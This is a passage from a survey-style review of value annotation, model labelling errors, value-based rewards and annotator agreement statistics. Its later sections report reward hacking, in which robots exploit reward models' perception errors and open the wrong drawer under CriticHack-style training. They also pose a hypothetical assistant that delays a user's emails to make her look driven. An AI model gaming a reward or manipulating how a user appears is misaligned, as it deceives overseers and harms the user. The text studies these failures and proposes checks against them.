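The 885 clips received 2,933 nonzero marks, a little over three per clip. The researchers converted each clip's marks into 38 yes/no labels, one for endorsing and one for confronting each value, so about 91% of the labels were "no". They then tried two main routes. In the direct route, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, received the video and the annotators' guidelines. In the two-step route, Gemini first turned the clip into a script with scene headings, action and dialogue. Either Gemini, using the same guidelines, or an encoder then labelled the script. The encoder was trained on two thirds of the clips and tested on the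 rest.

| Method | Endorsed | Confronted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, directly from video | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Gemini, from a script | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa (trained encoder), from a script | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Longformer (trained encoder), from a script | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The table gives weighted F-scores. Writing a script first helped mainly with confronted values. These are harder to identify because an annotator or model has to know what the absence of a value looks like, and influencers often convey it through irony. RoBERTa, which had trained on examples of confrontation, had the smallest drop in score from endorsed to confronted values.

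Longformer's recall was 0.99 or 1.00 for every endorsed value on which the researchers tested it, but its precision for achievement was only 0.36. It must have given the labels to nearly every clip. Such a model is useless, yet it scored 0.34 on endorsed values. Gemini's score of 0.48 is only 0.14 higher, a smaller improvement than it would seem against a baseline of zero.

Scripts also lose information. In one humorous clip, an influencer mimed driving a car and appeared to float around the room bumping into things, but the script left out that he was in the air. Newer models may do well enough on video to make the script unnecessary, as Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues suggest. Footage from a camera in Dana's office would be a harder test for any of these models, because Dana, unlike an influencer, isn't performing for viewers who have to get the point within seconds.

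### Which values models confuse

Chetvergov and colleagues tested newer models on the easier task of naming one main value per text. Across all twenty models, the first answer was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the first three answers 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized open model, did best, with a correct first answer 85.9% of the time.

It scored higher than the human annotators, who matched the reference labels in 78.1% of their individual judgements. But the reference labels came from two other language models. The researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed and took the highest-scoring ones for each value. The test thus favours clear cases and anything that labels texts the way language models do. Two people then labelled each text independently. At least one chose the reference value for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. On the texts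 that both people confirmed, the models' average rose only slightly, to 70.6%, and their main confusions were the same.

The largest confusion was between universalism and benevolence. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They typically treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. They also labelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity, compared with 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition, treating inherited custom as obedience. Stimulation and hedonism were confused in both directions.

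Different models made different errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. A company that replaced one of these models with another could conclude that its users' values had changed even if their behaviour had not. The errors also do not cancel out in large samples. The models' combined answers overstated "openness to change", the group containing self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, by 4.9 percentage points.

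### When models supply the labels

Despite these errors, models now do much of the annotation, because they are cheap and can work on data that no person should read. *Values in the Wild*, the largest example here, took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each. The paper focused on Claude's own values, but the model also found 2,483 different values that users had stated.

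The most common of these was "authenticity", in 3.8% of the conversations, followed by "efficiency" and "clarity". "Authenticity" came up most often in tasks that involved writing marketing content, fiction and career materials. A user who wants an advertisement to sound authentic is stating a requirement for the advertisement, which may have nothing to do with what the user treats as important in life. Dana would presumably get the same label if she asked for an authentic-sounding cover letter.

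Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is a weaker test than having people label the conversations themselves and comparing the labels. A reviewer shown "ambition" as a label for Dana's week might well accept it, but might also have accepted "fear of losing her job". The researchers also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own conversations because its training emphasised helpfulness. However, they think the shared training may help it recognise the principles behind its own answers.

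Other researchers compare a model's labels with the average of several people's. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) made this comparison on 4,503 of the posts collected by Epstein and colleagues, each with at least four annotators. The model's typical error against the average was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for a human annotator. The model is therefore a good substitute for a human annotator if a developer wants the average. But if four people rate a post 0, 2, 4 and 6 for achievement, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly, while each person is at least a point away from it, even though none of them answered 3.

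When one model is trained on another's labels, testing it against more of those labels is circular. Milkova and Rudnev trained an encoder on GPT-4's labels for 20,000 VKontakte posts. On 4,000 further posts, its F-score against GPT-4's labels was 0.71, which mainly measures how well the small model copied GPT-4. On a separate set of posts, its F-score against the majority of three human experts was 0.53, the same as GPT-4's.

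The encoder also copied GPT-4's errors. Among the posts that experts assigned to security, conformity or tradition, GPT-4 placed 9.9% under openness to change, and the encoder placed 16% there. Many of the posts on which GPT-4 and the experts disagreed in this way were about exhaustion or getting through a hard time. The experts thought the writers were trying to hold on to some stability, while GPT-4 apparently treated the struggle as personal growth. If Dana were frightened and posted about how tired she was, her post could easily get the wrong label for this reason.

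Milkova and Rudnev regard GPT-4's labels as a different but coherent interpretation, and they point out that GPT-4 differed from the experts most on values where the experts also disagreed among themselves. This is a fair defence of the label on a single ambiguous post, but a poor one of errors that mostly lean towards openness to change, because they distort every total computed from the labels. The models tested by Chetvergov and colleagues leaned the same way, though both studies used Russian texts and the lean may be weaker in other languages.

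In a later paper, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) report that different language models interpret values differently. They repeatedly studied where the labels produced with their prompt differed from the experts' and revised the prompt, which brought the labels closer to the experts'. They also had experts check the kinds of post on which errors kept recurring. This makes the process less circular, but only for errors the experts have already noticed, and the experts are still outsiders interpreting somebody else's post.

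### Predicting labels from different perspectives

Majority voting discards the answer of the annotator who ticked "security" for Dana. One way to keep that answer is to predict what each annotator would say, as Epstein and colleagues do for social media posts. *Labels have Human Values* describes a model that instead receives the text together with the value perspective behind a label. The researchers group annotations by the reasons annotators gave, by Schwartz's ten values, or by the annotators' age, ethnicity and similar characteristics. The first two methods classify each annotation separately, so the same person's annotations can reflect security in one case and achievement in the next.

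The model has a learned list of numbers for each group. It adds these numbers to the ones that represent the text and predicts the label from the sum. The same sentence about staying late at the office can then get "support" from the perspective of achievement and "oppose" from that of benevolence towards one's family. The training objective has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × (gap between predicted and actual label shares, summed over groups) + λ₂ × (squared size of the groups' numbers)

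The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count. The second part is for calibration, which means that within each group, labels the model gives a 70% probability should be positive about 70% of the time. The third part keeps the groups' numbers small.

The researchers tested this on a large set of everyday situations, with annotations grouped by Schwartz's values. The model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one with probability 0.89, compared with 0.72 for a model trained on majority labels. This comparison favors the new method, because at test time it still receives the perspective, which comes from the annotator's reason for the label it has to predict. Knowing that the reason was about family duty, for example, makes the label much easier to guess. A simpler model that also received the perspectives reached 0.87. The improvement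 in calibration is more convincing. On a measure where 1 is ideal, the new method scored 0.98, the simpler model 0.77 and the majority model 0.42.

To use such a model on Dana's week, a developer has to specify which perspective it should use. The developer can't specify Dana's own, the obvious choice, without already knowing what she values, which is what the annotators were asked to work out.

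## Using the learned labels to choose actions

A model that labels Dana's week "achievement" describes a record of something that has already happened. An assistant has to choose between things it hasn't done yet, such as putting her name forward for a project or asking her manager to confirm that her post is safe. To use the model for this, a developer needs a prediction of what each action would lead to, so that there is something to label, and a rule for weighing one value against another. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

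score of an action = sum over the values of (weight of the value × the model's output for that value in the predicted result)

Suppose the model gives the project 0.8 for achievement and 0.2 for security, and gives the talk with the manager 0.2 and 0.7. If achievement has a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, the project scores 0.56 and the talk 0.40. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the project scores 0.38 and the talk 0.55. The talk scores higher once the weight on achievement drops below about 0.45. The labels don't determine the weights, because an annotator who ticks "achievement" doesn't record how much security Dana would give up for it.

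The outputs are also poorly suited to choosing actions, because they estimate shares of annotators. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 means that more annotators would recognise achievement in the record, but in the sum it counts as more achievement for Dana.

### Robots that score their own plans

Roboticists have gone furthest in turning labels into objectives, mostly with labels for tasks, which are much easier to check than values. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier called DVD to predict whether two videos show the same task. They used human videos from a public collection of 220,837 clips, each with one of 174 action labels, and a small number of robot recordings. To set a task, a person shows the robot one video of somebody doing it. The robot then samples many movement sequences, uses a second model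 to predict the video each would produce, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video best matches the person's video.

In an unfamiliar toy kitchen, the version of the robot trained on six human tasks closed a door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left, a task missing from its training, in 14 of 20. The best results without human videos were 5 and 8. Versions trained on two, nine or twelve human tasks succeeded 7 to 11 times, so with only 20 attempts each, some of the six-task version's lead may be luck.

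*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier, LOReL, on crowd workers' descriptions of what a robot had done, whereas DVD learned from labels on human activity. The workers wrote 6,000 descriptions of 3,000 recordings, phrasing them as commands such as "close the drawer". LOReL compares the first image of an episode with a later one and predicts whether the change fulfils a command. A real robot that planned with LOReL succeeded in 66% of attempts across five tasks. The success rate was 36% when LOReL was trained without examples in which the first and last images were swapped.

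Because LOReL compares only two images, it can't represent a command such as "close the drawer slowly". This limit would be more serious for values, which often concern how or why someone acts.

The robot reward models of 2026 are much larger and start from general vision-language models. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on 45,072 examples, each a video with an instruction and a progress score from 1 to 5. Most available recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has only partly succeeded if the instruction was to put it on a shelf. Training a real robot on the model's scores raised its success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the reward instead, the robot reached 75%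 and 90%.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot, both to estimate progress and to compare attempts. On one task, the model raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's lower result to its tendency to give top scores to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object.

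In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had their model describe what had changed since the last step before estimating progress. Robots that began with random movements and had these estimates as their only reward learned 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for rival models, including Robometer, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With the general-purpose models, the robots quickly found ways to exploit the models' perception errors and earn high scores without doing the task.

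### Normal conduct as a second reward

A robot sent to fetch groceries will finish soonest if it leaves without paying. One answer is to keep the reward for the task and add another for behaving as people normally do. Md Sultan Al Nahian, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and others developed this approach in 2020 and 2021. They trained a classifier of normal conduct on stories, then gave an agent both rewards. In the simplest version, a weight λ balances them:

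total reward = task reward + λ × normality score

Suppose stealing the groceries earns a task reward of 8 because it is quick, paying for them earns 4, and standing politely in the shop earns 0. The classifier gives these actions normality scores of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.96. If λ, the weight on the normality score, is below 5, the robot steals. If λ is above about 67, it stands in the shop and doesn't get the groceries. Someone has to set λ between these values for the robot to pay, and the right range changes with the task.

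The talk *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* describes extracting such lessons from comics. Its examples come from *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so every panel comes with a verdict. The talk names "black and white morality" as a problem with this data. Its remedy is to give a language model the scene, the action and the verdict, and have it choose at least two values from a list and explain the choice. For example, when Goofus suggests that having company shouldn't stop another child from playing, the explanation is that he has broken the norm of being polite. This adds detail, but the model only has to find values that fit the given verdict and doesn't have to judge the action.

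Rewarding normal behaviour would do little to help Dana anyway. If everybody at her firm works late, working late is normal, whatever her reason for it.

### Ranking the available options

A system can also use predicted values only to rank options that somebody else has listed. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 written actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of twenty did the same for nine other qualities, including honesty, compassion and difficulty. The average rating became the reward in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know in advance.

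Wynn and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent would do better if its table of similarities between actions resembled people's judgements. The agent used this table to generalise, so a low rating for one theft also lowered its estimate for others. In each of 1,000 rounds it saw ten actions, picked one and received roughly that action's average rating. It trained on 25 of the 50 actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

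Similarity tables closer to people's judgements generally helped the agent choose better actions. Using people's own similarity judgements, the agent picked unfamiliar actions with an average morality rating of 71, and made a bad choice, meaning an action rated below 50, in about 18 of 1,000 rounds. With a table based on how similar the descriptions were in length, the average was 52 and there were about 438 bad choices. Compassion was harder, and the agent made about 410 bad choices even with the human table. For difficulty, tables closer to people's judgements gave no significant benefit on unfamiliar actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult. If so, an average rating would also be a poor guide to what Dana finds frightening.

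The morality task seemed easy for modern language models, since none of those tested in an added experiment averaged more than three immoral choices per run. But the experiment left out both hard parts of acting on labels. Each agent pursued one value at a time, so it never had to trade honesty against compassion. The reward was also the average rating itself, so an action could not be rated well and still count as bad.

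Ranking a social media feed again requires trade-offs between values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users set a weight for each of Schwartz's values, and the program orders posts by the weighted sum of the values a model finds in them. The weights therefore come from the person they affect. If a user lowers the weight on achievement and raises the weight on benevolence, posts about promotions move down the feed and posts about families move up. The stakes are also low, because the program only rearranges posts that people have already written. Even so, posts that the model mistakenly scores too high will be overrepresented at the top of the feed.

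### What selection does to errors

The top of any ranked list has this problem, and it gets worse as the list gets longer. Suppose the true values of an assistant's options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's score for each option is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution:

score = true value + error

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The option that scores 4.6 therefore has a true value of about 2.3.

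| Number of options | Score of the top-scoring option | Its true value | True value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows with every row, but so does the true value. If errors were always like this, an assistant's search would not need to be limited, and its user would only need to halve the values it predicts.

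Heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not vanishingly so, are much more damaging. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, half of them lie between −1 and 1, so the model looks about as accurate as before on a typical option. But the largest of 1,000 such errors is usually in the hundreds, while the true values hardly ever go above 4. The top-scoring option therefore wins because of its error, and its expected true value is close to 0, the same as that of an option picked at random. Searching more options now makes the choice worse, because it mostly finds bigger errors.

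Tests on held-out labels are bad at distinguishing the two cases. A model that gives a badly wrong label to one week in 5,000 will have an excellent average score on a test set of 1,000 weeks, which probably doesn't contain such a week. An assistant that uses the model to compare a million possible plans for a week will find about 200 with errors this bad.

### Producing the appearance of a value

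The calculation assumes that errors are independent of what the options look like. Labels come from people or models looking at a record, so the errors tend to favour whatever looks right. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed how this misleads a robot in training. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The researchers then trained it on different rewards, with these changes in percentage points:

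| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate under Robometer looked good, and so did the usual test of the reward model, in which Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures in that test were attempts in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to score low. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, Robometer ranked the success higher just 54% of the time, barely better than chance. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

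Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the robot's original behaviour:

new probability of an attempt ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

When β is large, optimisation is gentle, and a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both types became more common, and attempts that achieved little became rarer. As a rough illustration, if every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The actual figures after training were about 27% and 25%.

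Under stronger optimisation, the average score for each type of outcome matters less than which outcomes have the very highest scores. In one set of experiments, the highest-scoring outcomes were attempts to open the wrong drawer. These became the most common result as optimisation increased, while the success rate fell.

Value labels are open to the same failure, because most annotators label the values a record expresses. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever the model labels Dana's week as showing more achievement. The assistant could help her do better work, which is slow and uncertain. It could also hold back the emails she finishes in the afternoon and send them at ten at night, making her record look like that of a very driven person. The model would label this record as its annotators would, so training it to match their labels more accurately wouldn't help.

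### Fresh labels and caution

The most direct remedy is to label the system's own behaviour. Luo and colleagues propose running the robot before any training, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average scores of these groups. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, the developer should change the reward. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether these failures would increase, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, few enough for a person to watch, whereas a single training run contains 5,040.

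However, the labels go out of date because training produces behaviour that the robot didn't show at the start. A developer can keep labelling new attempts, but labelling all of them would remove the need for a reward model. New labels also capture only what the annotator can see. Anyone watching the video can tell which drawer opened, but an annotator who interprets long hours as ambition will interpret emails at ten at night the same way. The new labels will then reinforce the old mistake, which Dana could correct if the assistant asked her.

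Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and had Robometer score the scene again. On the robot's original attempts, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. To do this for Dana, a developer would need to know which changes in her week don't matter, and that depends on what she values.

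The other common remedy is to make the system more cautious, by penalising it for moving far from its original behaviour or by marking down options unlike anything in the training data, where the model's output is closer to a guess and people's own judgement may be unreliable too. If the model's errors are heavy-tailed, this can raise the true value of what the system chooses, because it has fewer chances to find a huge error. It mostly lowers that value if the errors are normally distributed. In the table above, an assistant that considers 10 options instead of 1,000 gets 1.1 instead of 2.3.

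Caution also doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong thing. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the robot's original behaviour already included wrong-drawer failures, and gentler optimisation only slowed their growth. Developers can train several models and distrust options that the models score differently, but models trained on the same labels will all repeat a mistake that all the annotators made. A cautious assistant may also reject good ideas because they are unusual. If few records in its training data show someone explaining to a colleague how promotions work, it will give that option a lower score, even though the explanation may be what Dana most needs to hear.

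## How far annotators agree with one another

An assistant may treat a person as ambitious or frightened depending on which annotator labelled her record. To check for this, researchers give several annotators the same records and measure how often their labels match. Low agreement can mean that the guidelines are unclear, that the annotators were careless, or that a record supports more than one reading. High agreement does not prove the labels right, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*.

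### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of judgements on which two annotators match, is misleadingly high for rare labels, just as accuracy is. Suppose two annotators each tick "security" for one office worker in ten without looking at the records. They will match on 82% of the records (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), almost always because both left the box empty. Agreement coefficients correct for this:

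coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance.

*Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators. Its chance agreement is how often they would agree if each ticked a label at random but at their own actual rate, as in the example. Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators by pooling their rates into a single rate p, so chance agreement for a yes/no label is p² + (1 − p)².

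*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and researchers can make some disagreements count more than others. With Schwartz's values, for example, they could treat "achievement" and "power" as a smaller disagreement than "achievement" and "benevolence". For yes/no labels with none missing, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

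*Gwet's AC1* uses the general formula but sets chance agreement for a yes/no label at 2p(1 − p), where p is the label's rate. At a rate of 0.1, chance agreement is 0.18, compared with 0.82 under kappa. For more than two categories, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives chance agreement as the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

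In the following invented example, two annotators label 100 office workers and disagree about 10 of them on each value.

| | Achievement | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Workers each annotator ticks | 50 | 10 |
| Workers both annotators tick | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When one annotator ticks "security", the other ticks it only half the time, so kappa and alpha are low. AC1 is high because both annotators left it unticked for 85 workers, which counts as agreement.

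Kappa can be very low even when annotators almost always agree, if a label hardly varies. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 items, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's explanation that kappa's chance term treats every label as if annotators had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues disagreed, arguing that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the cases are nearly all alike. If they are right, a low kappa for "security" correctly shows that the records contain too few clear cases to tell whether annotators can recognise it. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report both coefficients.

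AC1 has the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who had a one-in-five chance of ticking each label, and their AC1 averaged 0.53 even though they ticked at random. In a small worked example, three people looked for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences from the news. Their agreement was 0.23 with the chance term of Fleiss' kappa and 0.90 with that of AC1. Nobody had used 20 of the 31 labels, and removing those lowered AC1 to 0.65 but left the kappa-based figure at 0.23. A developer could therefore raise AC1 by adding irrelevant values to the form. Menzner and Leidner do not conclude that kappa is always better. An aircraft engineer who leaves a defect unticked is reporting that the part doesn't have it, and it matters whether a second engineer agrees. Agreement on unticked values matters in the same way only if the annotators considered each value.

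### What an AC1 of 0.77 means

Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues measured agreement on their TikTok clips with AC1, which they chose because it is suited to rare labels. AC1 was 0.77, which they describe as substantial agreement. The dataset contains 16,815 judgements (885 clips, each judged on 19 values), of which 2,933, or 17.4%, are nonzero.

The paper leaves out raw agreement and kappa, but these totals allow a rough estimate of both. The estimate assumes that both annotators used each mark about as often as it appears in the final dataset, and that AC1 covers all three marks (endorsed, absent and confronted). An AC1 of 0.77 then implies raw agreement of about 80% and a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.36, depending on the split between endorsed and confronted marks. If AC1 covered only whether a value was present, kappa would be about 0.43.

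Two people who marked clips at random at these rates would agree about 70% of the time and have an AC1 of roughly 0.65. On the same assumptions, when one annotator marked a value as endorsed or confronted, the other gave the same mark at most 44% of the time. Much of the agreement would be that a value was irrelevant to a clip, such as protecting nature in a clip of tennis. The annotators did much better than chance, but reading 0.77 as "right about three quarters of the time" would greatly overstate how reliable the individual marks are. The third annotator, who settled the differences, decided a large share of the values in the final dataset.

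### A thousand people read the same feeds

Epstein and colleagues ran the largest test of whether ordinary people see the same values in a post. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and sampled them so that rare values would appear more often. Each of the 1,079 annotators rated 30 posts, which produced 32,370 annotations, each covering all 19 values. A median of six people rated each post.

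The researchers first tried to give participants a shared understanding of the task. They practised on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and could not go on until they had chosen the right answers. They then took a test on four more posts. A pre-study had shown that each of these either clearly expressed the value of self-directed action or face, or clearly did not. Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to stop. The test was lenient, but it should have removed people who had not understood the task at all.

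Epstein and colleagues compared two people's ratings of a post by ranking the 19 values from most to least strongly expressed according to each person, then calculating the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between them. Epstein and colleagues compared people with models in the same way.

| A person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
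|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| One other person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.29 |
| The fine-tuned model, personalised | 0.33 |

Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative. Most ratings are 0, so raising a single value by one point can move it past many others in the ranking. Suppose one person gives a post 1 for achievement, another gives it 1 for face, and both give everything else 0. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is just below zero. If both rate every value 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average. The figures are therefore better for comparing rows of the table than for judging how much people agree overall.

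A simpler measure also shows considerable disagreement. On the scale from 0 to 6, a person's rating differed from the average of the others' ratings by 1.11 points on average. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.62 points, and smallest for personal security, at 0.41. If nearly everyone gives personal security a 0 on nearly every post, the average gap will be small even if they disagree about the few posts that express it, so the small gap doesn't show that annotators are good at recognising those posts.

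One post in the dataset reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" Its annotators all agreed that it expressed strong concern for other people's welfare and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others. This disagreement looks more like a difference of interpretation than a mistake.

Statistical evidence also suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. People who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, including hedonism and humility. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. An ambitious annotator would then be more likely to see ambition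 in Dana's late evenings, and an anxious one to see fear. But people who care about security may instead be better at noticing it, and the correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The personalised model used this regularity. In a pre-study, 51 people rated all 19 values in the same 30 posts, and the researchers picked the 25 post-value pairs that best captured how people differed. Every participant in the main study rated those 25 pairs. A separate model for each value combined these ratings with the fine-tuned model's predictions to estimate what that participant would see in a new post. The rise from 0.29 to 0.33 is modest, but careless clicking would not have helped to predict anyone's answers to other posts. A predictable difference can still be a mistake, because someone who has misunderstood the word "humility" will misapply it predictably too.

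In a much smaller experiment, annotators mostly agreed on what a comment was about but hardly at all on the values behind it. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five people to label 50 comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices about energy policy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for topic, 0.17 for sentiment and 0.01 for values. The annotators chose from 54 detailed labels, which the researchers later grouped into 20. With so many options and so few comments, the exact figure means little.

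Dobrinoiu and colleagues then had a language model predict each annotator's value labels. Its average F-score was 0.22 without any information about the annotator and 0.35 with ten examples of how that person had labelled sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. One of the ten examples was the comment whose values the model had to predict, so the improvement may come partly from extra information about the comment rather than about the annotator. One way to test this would be to give the model another annotator's labels and see how much of the improvement remains.

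### Refining definitions until people agree

Annotators can agree much better when researchers keep revising the definitions. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), two people looked for Schwartz's ten values in 240 pieces of advice written by an AI model. Their kappa for whether a value was present was 0.75 according to the main text and 0.81 according to the appendix. The researchers also built a model called ValueJudge to do the same job, and repeatedly compared its labels with people's and revised the definitions. The final version reached a kappa of about 0.62 with the human labels. Without a figure from before the revisions, it is hard to tell how much the revisions improved agreement.

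Some of the revisions probably removed noise. Annotators should now label self-direction only when the advice emphasises a person's own judgement, not whenever somebody makes a choice. Nearly all advice involves a choice, so an annotator who had ticked self-direction every time would probably accept the correction. The revised definition of benevolence excludes general politeness, which fits Schwartz's account of benevolence as concern for the people one is close to.

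Other revisions rule out readings that a sensible person might defend. Hedonism no longer includes comfort or relief from stress unless enjoyment is the main goal. If an annotator labels a quiet evening without worry as hedonism, that label now counts as a mistake. The researchers are entitled to choose a narrow meaning for their own purpose, but the higher agreement then shows only that annotators can follow the definition, not that people in general see the same values in the advice.

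The ValueJudge prompt goes further, instructing the model to leave a value out when uncertain and to include it only if the recommendation would change without it. If Dana's annotators followed the same rule, two people who both thought it 60% likely that she feared for her job would leave "security" blank. Their annotations would match perfectly, but the dataset would not record the suspicion they shared.

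A developer can test whether revising the guidelines has removed noise or legitimate readings by showing annotators their earlier labels beside the new definition. If they say they had overlooked something, the old disagreement was noise. If they understand the definition but still see the value as they did before, the revision has only stopped them from recording that reading. It would also help to have people label the same records twice, some weeks apart, since a reading that someone repeats is less likely to be a slip. Testing the revised guidelines with new annotators would help too, because annotators who have discussed hard cases together may agree through shared habits that aren't in the guidelines.

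In another part of the project, Rakshit and colleagues asked a model which values advice should encourage and varied the wording of the question. The model's answers matched across wordings 98% of the time when the definitions of the values were phrased as actions, compared with 92% for textbook definitions. They kept the textbook definitions anyway because the others might have biased the answers.

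Clear guidelines are still the right place to start. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models in their recognition test only the names of the values, without definitions, which may explain some of the confusion. But participants in Epstein and colleagues' study disagreed even after training. More detailed guidelines might have reduced this disagreement, at the risk of leading participants to report what the researchers wanted them to see in the posts instead of what they saw themselves.

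### Combining labels that still differ

Majority voting is the usual next step. It works well when annotators are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right about a yes/no label, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But when most annotators would get a label wrong, adding more makes the majority vote less accurate, even though it makes the dataset look more reliable. If Dana is afraid and only 40% of annotators would notice, a majority of three notices 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

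In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more careful method that allows annotators to have different error rates. It assumes that every record has one true label, which nobody sees. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator gives each wrong answer. It then recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

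Suppose a fifth of records express security. Anna ticks it for 80% of the records that do and 5% of those that don't. Ben and Carl are less discerning, and each tick it for 30% and 10%. Only Anna ticks it for Dana. The odds that Dana's record expresses security are then

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.80 / 0.05) × (0.70 / 0.90)² ≈ 2.4

or a probability of about 71%. A majority vote would have rejected the label, while this method accepts it because Anna rarely ticks security without cause.

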